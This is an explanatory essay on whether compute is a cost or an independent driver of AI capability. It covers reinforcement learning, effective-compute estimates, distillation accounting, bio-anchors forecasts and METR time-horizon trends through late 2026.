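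In a smaller experiment, *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason about mathematics, then made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to finish. Its score on a 30-problem competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, then levelled off after about six extensions. Too many extensions could trap the model in repetitive loops. The exact numbers mean little because the gain was so small, but the levelling off is what one would expect if a model keeps returning to the same mistaken idea.

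Separate attempts avoid that trap, although they have limits too. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If its success rate is zero, more attempts don't help. The user also needs a way to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a program with good tests and hard for a business plan.

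*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. In those experiments, reinforcement learning had mostly made existing abilities reliable, so the compute used for training in effect replaced repeated attempts during use. It is unclear whether this also holds for GLM-5.3, whose training was much longer and covered very different tasks. The ExploitGym results compare only two time limits, whereas Yue and colleagues allowed models hundreds of attempts.

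Developers can also use more compute per token. In *Parallel Scaling Law for Language Models* (2025), the model processes P differently transformed copies of the input in parallel, using the same main parameters for each, and combines the outputs. This helped about as much as increasing the parameters by an amount proportional to log P, so going from two copies to four helps about as much as going from four to eight. For the same improvement, the method added up to 22 times less memory and up to 6 times less delay than a larger model would.

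The model has to learn the transformations, so this is not purely a test of inference compute, which makes it more useful for the dispute about causes. If every training token passes through the network P times, compute is roughly 6NDP, so a developer can raise it by increasing P while N and D stay almost fixed. An equation containing only N and D would predict no improvement, but performance improved. As with repeated text, the cost reading can explain this only by counting the extra calculation as part of the procedure.

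### Ord's objections

Toby Ord accepts that these methods work but thinks they use compute very inefficiently. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) collects his essays on the subject and his exchanges with readers. He estimates that a model can gain 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pre-training.

Such numbers follow from the formulas above. Suppose an attempt is 100,000 tokens long and ends in a pass or a fail. Generating it and learning from it takes as many operations as pre-training on about 133,000 tokens. The attempt's score carries at most one bit, while that much pre-training text, at a loss of 1.92, carries about 370,000 bits that the model did not predict. For a 1,000-token attempt, the equivalent text would carry about 3,700 such bits.

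The best reply is that some bits are more useful than others. Most of those 370,000 bits are noise that no model could predict. About 20,000 remain if we count only the part of the loss above the floor of 1.82, and many of those concern things like the phrasing of web pages. For someone who wants a model that can program, one bit about whether a repair worked may be more useful. A pre-trained model also already has much of the necessary knowledge, so reinforcement learning may need only enough information to select good ways of using it. GLM-5.3 is evidence that reinforcement learning can achieve a lot, but we don't know how much compute it took.

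Ord's other objection is to charts that plot test scores against compute on a logarithmic axis. Each equal step along that axis multiplies the compute, so a straight line can look like steady progress even though each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again. If, for illustration, every tripling of GLM-5.3's time limit on ExploitGym solved another 25 tasks, solving half of the 869 tasks would take about 12 more triplings beyond six hours, or more than 500,000 times the compute. The line would still rise steadily on a logarithmic axis but would soon look almost flat on an ordinary one.

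A logarithmic axis is the natural choice when inputs grow by multiplication, as compute has done for years, and when operations keep getting cheaper. In the discussion with Ord, Ben West makes the stronger point that the value of better models may also grow exponentially. If a model that can do a two-day task is worth far more than twice as much as one that can do a one-day task, using many times the compute to get it could make sense. He cites OpenAI's charts, in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue and suspects that higher revenue let the company afford more compute.

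Nor does Ord expect developers to abandon any of these uses of compute. He recommends dividing it between pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference in proportion to how much each improves capability per doubling. The rule follows from a simple model in which capability is

a₁·ln C₁ + a₂·ln C₂ + a₃·ln C₃,

where the three values of C add up to a fixed budget. The last unit of compute should help equally in each use, so a₁/C₁, a₂/C₂ and a₃/C₃ must be equal, and each share of the budget is proportional to its a. Ord suggests a ratio of perhaps 3:1:2, with the share for pre-training likely to fall as good text runs out. The model assumes that the three uses help independently, which is doubtful given that Khatri and colleagues' larger model got so much more from the same reinforcement learning.

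In February 2026, Ord thought that compute for reinforcement learning could still grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. He therefore expected a noticeable slowdown to start in 2027, unless developers found another productive use for compute. He also warned that benchmarks now overstate general progress, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and benchmarks tend to contain such tasks.

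## Records of past models: how much progress is credited to compute

Several researchers have used statistics on released models to divide the credit for progress among compute, data and recipes, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions.

### What the records contain

Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,700 models. According to Our World in Data, 1,102 of them count as notable, for example because they set a new record or many people used them. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, in February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate, about 9.4×10²⁶ FLOP.

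Epoch also looked at where the growth came from, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest at their release. Their compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. The number of chips rose about 1.7-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.5-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. (These multiply to a little less than 4.2 because Epoch lacks some of the figures for some models.)

About half of the notable models have no compute estimate, and many of those are the newest leading models. A chart of capability against compute therefore leaves out many of the cases that matter most for the dispute.

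The figures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. By this count, GPT-5 took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that market pressure left OpenAI too little time to scale up post-training. Its prediction for GPT-6 has proved correct, at least by Epoch's own estimates.

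### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better recipes since a reference year. If a new recipe reaches an old model's loss with a third of the operations, the effective compute of a run with that recipe is three times its actual compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated this efficiency gain from about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They used each model's loss on one of three standard collections of text, and started from Hoffmann and colleagues' equation. They then assumed that better recipes make every parameter and every token worth more as time passes:

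N_eff = N·e^(at) and D_eff = D·e^(bt),

where t is the number of years since the reference year and a and b are fitted rates. Effective compute is then 6·N_eff·D_eff, or C·e^((a+b)t), and the efficiency gain doubles every ln 2/(a + b) years.

Ho and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, the slow end implies a gain of about 190-fold and the fast end about 17 million-fold. Their central extrapolation is a 22,000-fold gain since 2014, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. They point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

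"Algorithmic progress in language models" uses Shapley values to divide the credit for lower loss. This method makes the changes one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one lowers the loss. Scaling up parameters and data received 60–95% of the credit, and better algorithms received 5–40%. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, for instance, more parameters received 57%, more data 36% and better algorithms about 7%.

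Ho and colleagues describe the combined share of parameters and data as the contribution of compute. But their equation, like Hoffmann and colleagues', has no term for compute, so someone who considers compute a cost rather than an independent cause of capability could accept all these percentages.

### A test with compute alone

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tried an equation that replaced N and D with C but kept a term for the year, which allowed recipes to improve over time. They tested it by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest, and predicting the missing model's loss.

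| Equation | Mean squared error on the missing models |
|---|---|
| Parameters, data and year (preferred) | 0.05 |
| Parameters and data, without the year | 0.06–0.07 |
| Compute and year | 0.72 |

Leaving out a decade of improvements in training recipes made the predictions slightly worse, while combining parameters and data into a single compute term made the error about 15 times as large. The fitted exponent for compute was 0.004, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.012. At that exponent, a million times as much compute would reduce the part of the loss that depends on compute by only 5%.

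Ho and colleagues' main explanation is that an equation in C ignores how compute is split between parameters and data, so it predicts the same loss for a one-parameter model as for a sensible model with equal compute. Real models were never that lopsided, but the ratio of parameters to data in their sample still varied by more than five orders of magnitude. If that range were centred on the best ratio, models at either end would be about 18 times too large or too small, and the simplified scaling equation implies they would waste more than 90% of their compute.

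Some of the compute equation's large error probably comes from the fitting procedure, though. The preferred equation explained about 91% of the variation in the missing models' losses, which implies that predicting the average loss for every model would have given an error of roughly 0.54. The compute equation did worse than that, even though setting its exponent to zero could have given the same constant prediction.

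Ho and colleagues also understated the compute of models that trained on the same data more than once, because they took D to be the size of the dataset. A model that made 40 passes over its dataset would appear with a fortieth of its real compute. The test is good evidence that C is not sufficient when developers divide it in very different ways, but the exponent of 0.004 shouldn't be read as the true return to compute.

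### When recipe gains grow with scale

Effective compute assumes that a better training recipe multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with old and new recipes at several scales. Most of the changes since 2017, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each saved less than half the compute, and the saving was about the same at every scale they tried.

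The switch to transformers was different because it saved a larger share of compute at lower losses. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3×10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since LSTMs. The switch to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better split between parameters and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, the two account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At small scales, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

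These numbers are rough. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and used about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even if the curves still match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The 3.7-fold gain from a better split relies on Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected, so it may be too high. The evidence that transformers gain more from compute than LSTMs do is much stronger than the evidence for any of the totals.

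Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves show why this makes it hard to divide the credit. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of C, and let r be 0 for the LSTM and 1 for the modern transformer. Then

log₁₀(L − 1.9) = 1.60 − 0.067x + r·(0.34 − 0.026x).

The product of r and x is an interaction term. It means that the effect of the recipe depends on compute, and the effect of compute on the recipe. The equation gives these reducible losses:

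| | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

Suppose a field moves from the top left of the table to the bottom right. If it changes the recipe first, the new recipe lowers the reducible loss by 17%, and the extra compute then lowers what remains by 72%. If it adds compute first, the compute lowers the loss by 60%, and the new recipe then lowers what remains by 42%. On a logarithmic scale, the recipe gets 12% of the credit in the first case and 37% in the second. A Shapley calculation would give the average, about 25%, which is not the recipe's share in either case.

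The split also depends on the unit of measurement. The transformer lowers plain loss by about 0.56 at both scales, so the interaction happens to vanish between these two points and the recipe gets 22% of the credit in either order. Measured in compute, the transformer's advantage is a factor of 15 at the smaller scale and more than 3,000 at the larger one. (The 352-fold figure is lower because it refers to an early transformer that divides its compute badly.) Effective compute measures progress in this second way, so the dependence on scale affects it most.

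*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version for illustration. Economists often write capability as A·T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, but the paper considers min(A, T)·T. With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Doubling A leaves capability at 100, while doubling T raises it to 400. Once T is larger than A, doubling either one doubles capability. Under this formula, a developer who stopped adding compute would soon stop gaining from better algorithms.

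Interactions also make the measured speed of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the same models' advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold. A forecast that adds "algorithmic progress" to growing compute could therefore count some of the effect of compute twice.

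These interactions are hard to measure directly from past models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but it had too few starting models at different scales to tell whether the savings grew with compute. Its estimates of how much capability rose each year with compute held fixed ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its scale.

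### Better data or better models

"Recipe" includes the choice of data, which Ho and colleagues could not separate from better ways of using it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the two experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They then trained combinations of the two, so that a 2019 model could learn from 2025 data and vice versa, with compute budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

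A model's loss partly reflects how closely its training text resembles the test text, so they could not compare losses and instead used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and better models to 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, together they are equivalent to about 44 times as much compute over six years, or a doubling every 13 months. This rate is near the slow end of Ho and colleagues' interval, although the periods and tests differ.

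The 2019 training collection, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, collections like UltraFineWeb were built from scrapes of the whole internet, with a trained classifier selecting the text most likely to improve a model. So some of the progress credited to data should be credited to the compute used to prepare it, which is not counted in the final model's C.

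Gains from data and from models were mostly independent. Adding an effect for each year's data to an effect for each year's model explained 88% of the variation in scores. This doesn't conflict with the interaction Gundlach and colleagues found, which is between recipes and compute. Patel and Han's comparison also leaves out the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because its earliest recipe, for 2019, is GPT-2's, which already used a transformer.

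This experiment is especially useful as a check on the historical estimates because rival companies did not choose which models got the best data. But its runs were small, and GPT-6 Astra used about 94 million times as much compute as the largest of them. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text, and strict filtering can leave so little text that a large model has to be trained on it dozens of times. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and letting it run across many chips. Those problems hardly arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the 3.7-fold gain leaves out most of the benefit.

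Within those limits, the result fits poorly with a strong lever reading, because two developers with the same budget in 2025 could have differed by a factor of 12 in effective compute if one used old data. But Patel and Han can express the value of data in units of compute only because more compute also improved the scores.

### Why correlation is not enough

A company with a large compute budget usually also has better data, more experienced staff and newer training methods. Any of these may improve its models, but a regression that includes only compute attributes all their effects to compute, a problem statisticians call confounding.

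*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a bias that more data would not fix. Ho and colleagues' method assumes that training recipes improve smoothly over time and are equally good at every lab in a given year. But a lab tests its recipe in small runs before deciding how much data and compute to use. If labs with unusually good recipes make larger runs, the method credits scale with some of the benefit of the recipe. If a lab with a good recipe makes a smaller run because that is enough to beat its competitors, the method gives scale too little credit.

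Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of algorithmic progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a lab's hidden advantage and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Whitfill suggests that the bias may be large in practice, because experiments put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' figure is 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap would mean that Ho and colleagues overstate algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. But their preferred equation has no floor, and leaving out the floor makes exponents look smaller, as it did for Kaplan and colleagues. The omission should also shrink the measured effect of each year by a similar proportion. The rate of progress depends on the ratio of that effect to the exponent, so it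 may be much less biased than the exponent itself. Ho and colleagues did try adding a floor, but the fit put it at about zero, which is implausible for human text. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass, and it is probably too high.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to control for differences between companies. It covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, and measures performance on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions. Its equation predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), from the logarithm of compute, the release period and the developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69% correct.

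Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models. At the frontier it seemed to explain far more. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last, the log-odds rose by 2.5:

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the developers | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the two models | −1.3 |

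Compute accounts for more than the whole gain. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, over four times Epoch's highest figure for any model. Capping the estimate at that figure would lower compute's contribution to about 2.4, still nearly all of the gain. The slope matters more, because among the larger models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.47, and with that slope compute contributes 1.7. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from this outside source, compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

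Recipes mattered much more below the frontier. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. Within a single company, after adjusting for date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Compute was a poor predictor of how well models below the frontier performed.

Including the developer in the equation removes any advantage that a company has in all its models, but not one that it saves for its largest. OpenAI is unlikely to have given its biggest budget to a recipe that had done badly in small tests, so Whitfill's objection applies here too. The frontier result shows that the best models came from much larger runs, but not that a company with an ordinary recipe could have caught up by using more compute.

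The number of staff is a further confounder, and hardly any of these equations include it. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as A·K^0.2·L^0.8, where K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. In this model, doubling computing power alone raises output by only 15%. Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from the share of research organisations' output that goes to wages, so the small exponent on K is not evidence that compute matters little. K is also total computing power, not the compute of any one AI model. But their model fits long-run trends in papers and patents reasonably well, and it shows how a growing workforce could account for progress that someone looking only at a chart of compute would attribute to chips.

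Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to run experiments that assign compute or recipes at random. The other is to find an "instrument", an event that changes how much compute a lab has without changing how good its methods are. A late delivery of chips might qualify if it affected only some labs.

### Distillation and whose compute counts

Distillation makes it unclear even what counts as a model's training compute. In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from the one token that came next in the text. In distillation, a trained teacher model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a student model learns to reproduce those probabilities. The student gets more information from each token, and much of it exists only because somebody trained the teacher.

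Suppose the teacher has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla. The student has 7 billion parameters and trains on 140 billion tokens. Training the student takes compute, and so does running the teacher on those 140 billion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token.

| What the total includes | Compute | Compared with the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5.9×10²¹ FLOP | 1 |
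| The above and the teacher's predictions | 2.5×10²² FLOP | 4.3 times |
| The above and a hundredth of the teacher's training, shared among 100 students | 3.1×10²² FLOP | 5.3 times |
| The student's training, the teacher's predictions and all of the teacher's training | 6.1×10²³ FLOP | 104 times |

Each of these figures is reasonable for some purpose. The choice between them can decide whether distillation saves compute, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer wants one student and has to train a teacher for it, ordinary training produces a better model for the same total compute. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation is more efficient up to a compute budget that grows with the size of the student. With enough data or compute, ordinary training does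 at least as well.

Researchers account for distillation differently. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis because they expected such models to scale differently. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports that its method needed 16.4 GPU-hours of student training, compared with 18.8 and 36.9 for two rival methods, but the figure excludes the teacher's preparation and reinforcement learning.

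The same problem affects one of Mertens and colleagues' main results. They find that the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Busbridge and colleagues list Minitron among models made by distillation. The 10^21.4 figure matches the compute for training 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, so it excludes the compute used for the teacher. The 50-fold saving is real for a company that already has a suitable teacher, but it may be much smaller or may not exist for one starting from nothing.

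The teacher's compute plus the student's is not a good measure of the student's capability either. Busbridge and colleagues found that a teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's loss, and that beyond a certain point a better teacher produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it. In that case, training the teacher with more compute increases the total compute but makes the student less capable.

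Those who see compute as a cost rather than an independent cause can count what the teacher model supplies as data, as they can with the attempts in reinforcement learning. But a chart that shows only the student model's training compute will make compute look less important than it was.

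## Forecasts that treat compute as a requirement and forecasts that treat it as a driver

Some forecasters treat compute as a cost of producing a model, so they estimate how much a future system would need and then work out when a developer could pay for it. Others treat compute as an independent cause of capability and model capability as a function of it, which means that slower growth in compute leads to slower progress. Both approaches also depend on assumptions about how fast training methods improve.

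### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast that treats compute as a requirement is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". She forecast when a transformative AI model might be trained, which readers usually took to mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. She estimated how much compute training such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly compute would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend.

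Nobody could measure the compute requirement, so Cotra estimated it from biology. Several of her estimates started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied with how far ahead the model had to plan, from seconds to years. She based a much higher estimate on the calculations in all animal brains over evolutionary history. She then took a weighted average of these estimates.

A simplified version with constant growth shows how a date follows from these inputs. Suppose the target needs F operations with 2020 algorithms, the largest run of 2020 used C₀, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year. The wait in years is

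ln(F/C₀)/ln g.

If the target needs 10¹² times as much compute as the largest training run of 2020, the wait is about 22 years when g, the yearly growth factor, is 3.6 and about 12 years when it is 10.7. A tenfold error in F, the compute required, moves the date by less than two years at either rate.

Those two values of g are roughly the one Cotra assumed and the actual one. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, takes them from a 2025 review by John Crox. Crox compared Epoch's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model to include AI speeding up its own development.

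| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gains from better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 model called AlexNet halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that doesn't exist yet. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this component than on the other three. Even with the unadjusted 1.7, effective compute would have grown less than 5-fold a year in her forecast, so her choice of evidence contributed more to the shortfall than her adjustment did. Alexander's explanation is that algorithms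 improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. This is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the gain from transformers grew with scale.

Cotra's median date was 2053, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. Davidson's version gave 2043, and with Epoch's growth rates it gives 2030. Alexander considers this a success for the method, because correcting one or two inputs brings the forecast in line with current opinion. But agreement with other forecasters is a weak test, because their opinions are not independent evidence and nobody can check the dates until AGI exists. Correcting the growth rate also doesn't test the estimate of how much compute AGI requires.

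Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, had objected to that part because he distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that none has appeared. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more practical criticism that Cotra should have used ranges that change over time, rather than single values, for inputs like algorithmic efficiency. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. On the cost reading, this error is predictable, because she came close on the amount of compute but badly underestimated how much recipes would improve.

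### What a time horizon measures

Forecasts of the second kind need a measure of capability that can keep rising. A common choice is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of roughly this form:

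p(T) = 1/(1 + (T/H)^b),

where T is the human time for a task, p is the model's chance of success, and b controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, which the model may finish much faster than a person would. The model's chance of success can also be well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knew the code might need much less time.

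From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The older rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year and the newer one by about 10.

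Even forecasters who follow these measurements closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others.

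The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress may have been easier in some periods than in others even where METR's chart shows a straight line.

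### How the horizon comes to follow compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start with the assumption that the horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A·C).

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. Their other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ)·E^λ.

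E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. A positive φ means improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Researchers don't appear in the equation, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research more than labour does.

Let r with a subscript be the yearly growth rate of a quantity, measured as the change in its logarithm. The first equation gives

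r_Y = s·(r_C + r_A),

where s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The second implies that r_A is proportional to E^λ/A^φ. If algorithms improve too fast for the growth in experiments, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows; if they improve too slowly, it speeds up. The rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, at

r_A = (λ/φ)·r_E.

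Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. Both kinds of compute then grow at the same rate r, and

r_Y = s·(1 + λ/φ)·r.

In principle, s could change as AI models improve. But the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if s stayed constant. That makes F a power law. If it remains one, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

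The conclusion depends heavily on the equation for algorithms. Under this equation, experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms, so all progress ultimately comes from compute. The two historical trends would look the same if a growing workforce had driven much of the progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the equation. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, if the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year.

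Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether s is constant, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which includes several model sizes trained with nearly the same recipe. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in log horizon within each family and benchmark, though the line flattened for the largest models. The Llama models had all trained on the same text, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter. They therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' equation. Correcting in this way for how developers had split compute between model size and data raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

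The corrected slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute with an unchanged recipe would multiply the horizon by about 2.8. But the estimate comes from only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress must happen after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2032 would slip by four.

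A slope that falls as compute grows fits the two families slightly better, and it lengthens the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

### Progress that compute growth doesn't explain

By November 2026, models had reached a horizon of about a week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work in the summer of 2027, well before the earlier of Whitfill and colleagues' two dates. Their model can explain the faster doubling only if compute has also grown faster. If compute had been growing 4.3-fold a year, as it has for notable models since 2010, shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require growth of about 17-fold a year. No growth rate in Epoch's 2026 figures is close to that.

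Compute for reinforcement learning probably grew very fast for a while because it started from a small base. That growth could explain part of the acceleration even if progress is still linked to compute, and this effect would fade once reinforcement learning took a large share of total training compute. METR's new tasks also make the old and new rates harder to compare.

AI may also be doing more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most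 informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress without extra compute. Algorithms are only one source of capability, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour with that compute fixed, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

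This conflicts with an equation that leaves labour out. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model stops applying once AI can improve its own algorithms fast enough to accelerate progress without more chips. Compute could still be a driver in a broader sense, because AI systems that do research run on compute. But the amount of work they can do is not simply proportional to the number of operations. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the compute behind it grew 2.6-fold.

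### A slowdown in index points

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. Assume that the index is linear in the logarithm of effective compute. If all progress follows training compute, the yearly gain is then proportional to the logarithm of compute's growth factor. A fall from 4.3-fold to 2-fold growth gives

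14 × ln 2/ln 4.3 ≈ 6.7 points a year.

If half of the 14 points comes from recipe gains that don't depend on compute, only the other half shrinks:

7 + 7 × ln 2/ln 4.3 ≈ 10.3 points a year.

The table adds a growth factor of 1.4, which is about what a company would get from cheaper compute alone if its spending stayed flat.

| Yearly growth in compute | All progress follows compute | Half comes from independent recipe gains |
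|---|---|---|
| 4.3-fold | 14 points | 14 points |
| 2-fold | 6.7 points | 10.3 points |
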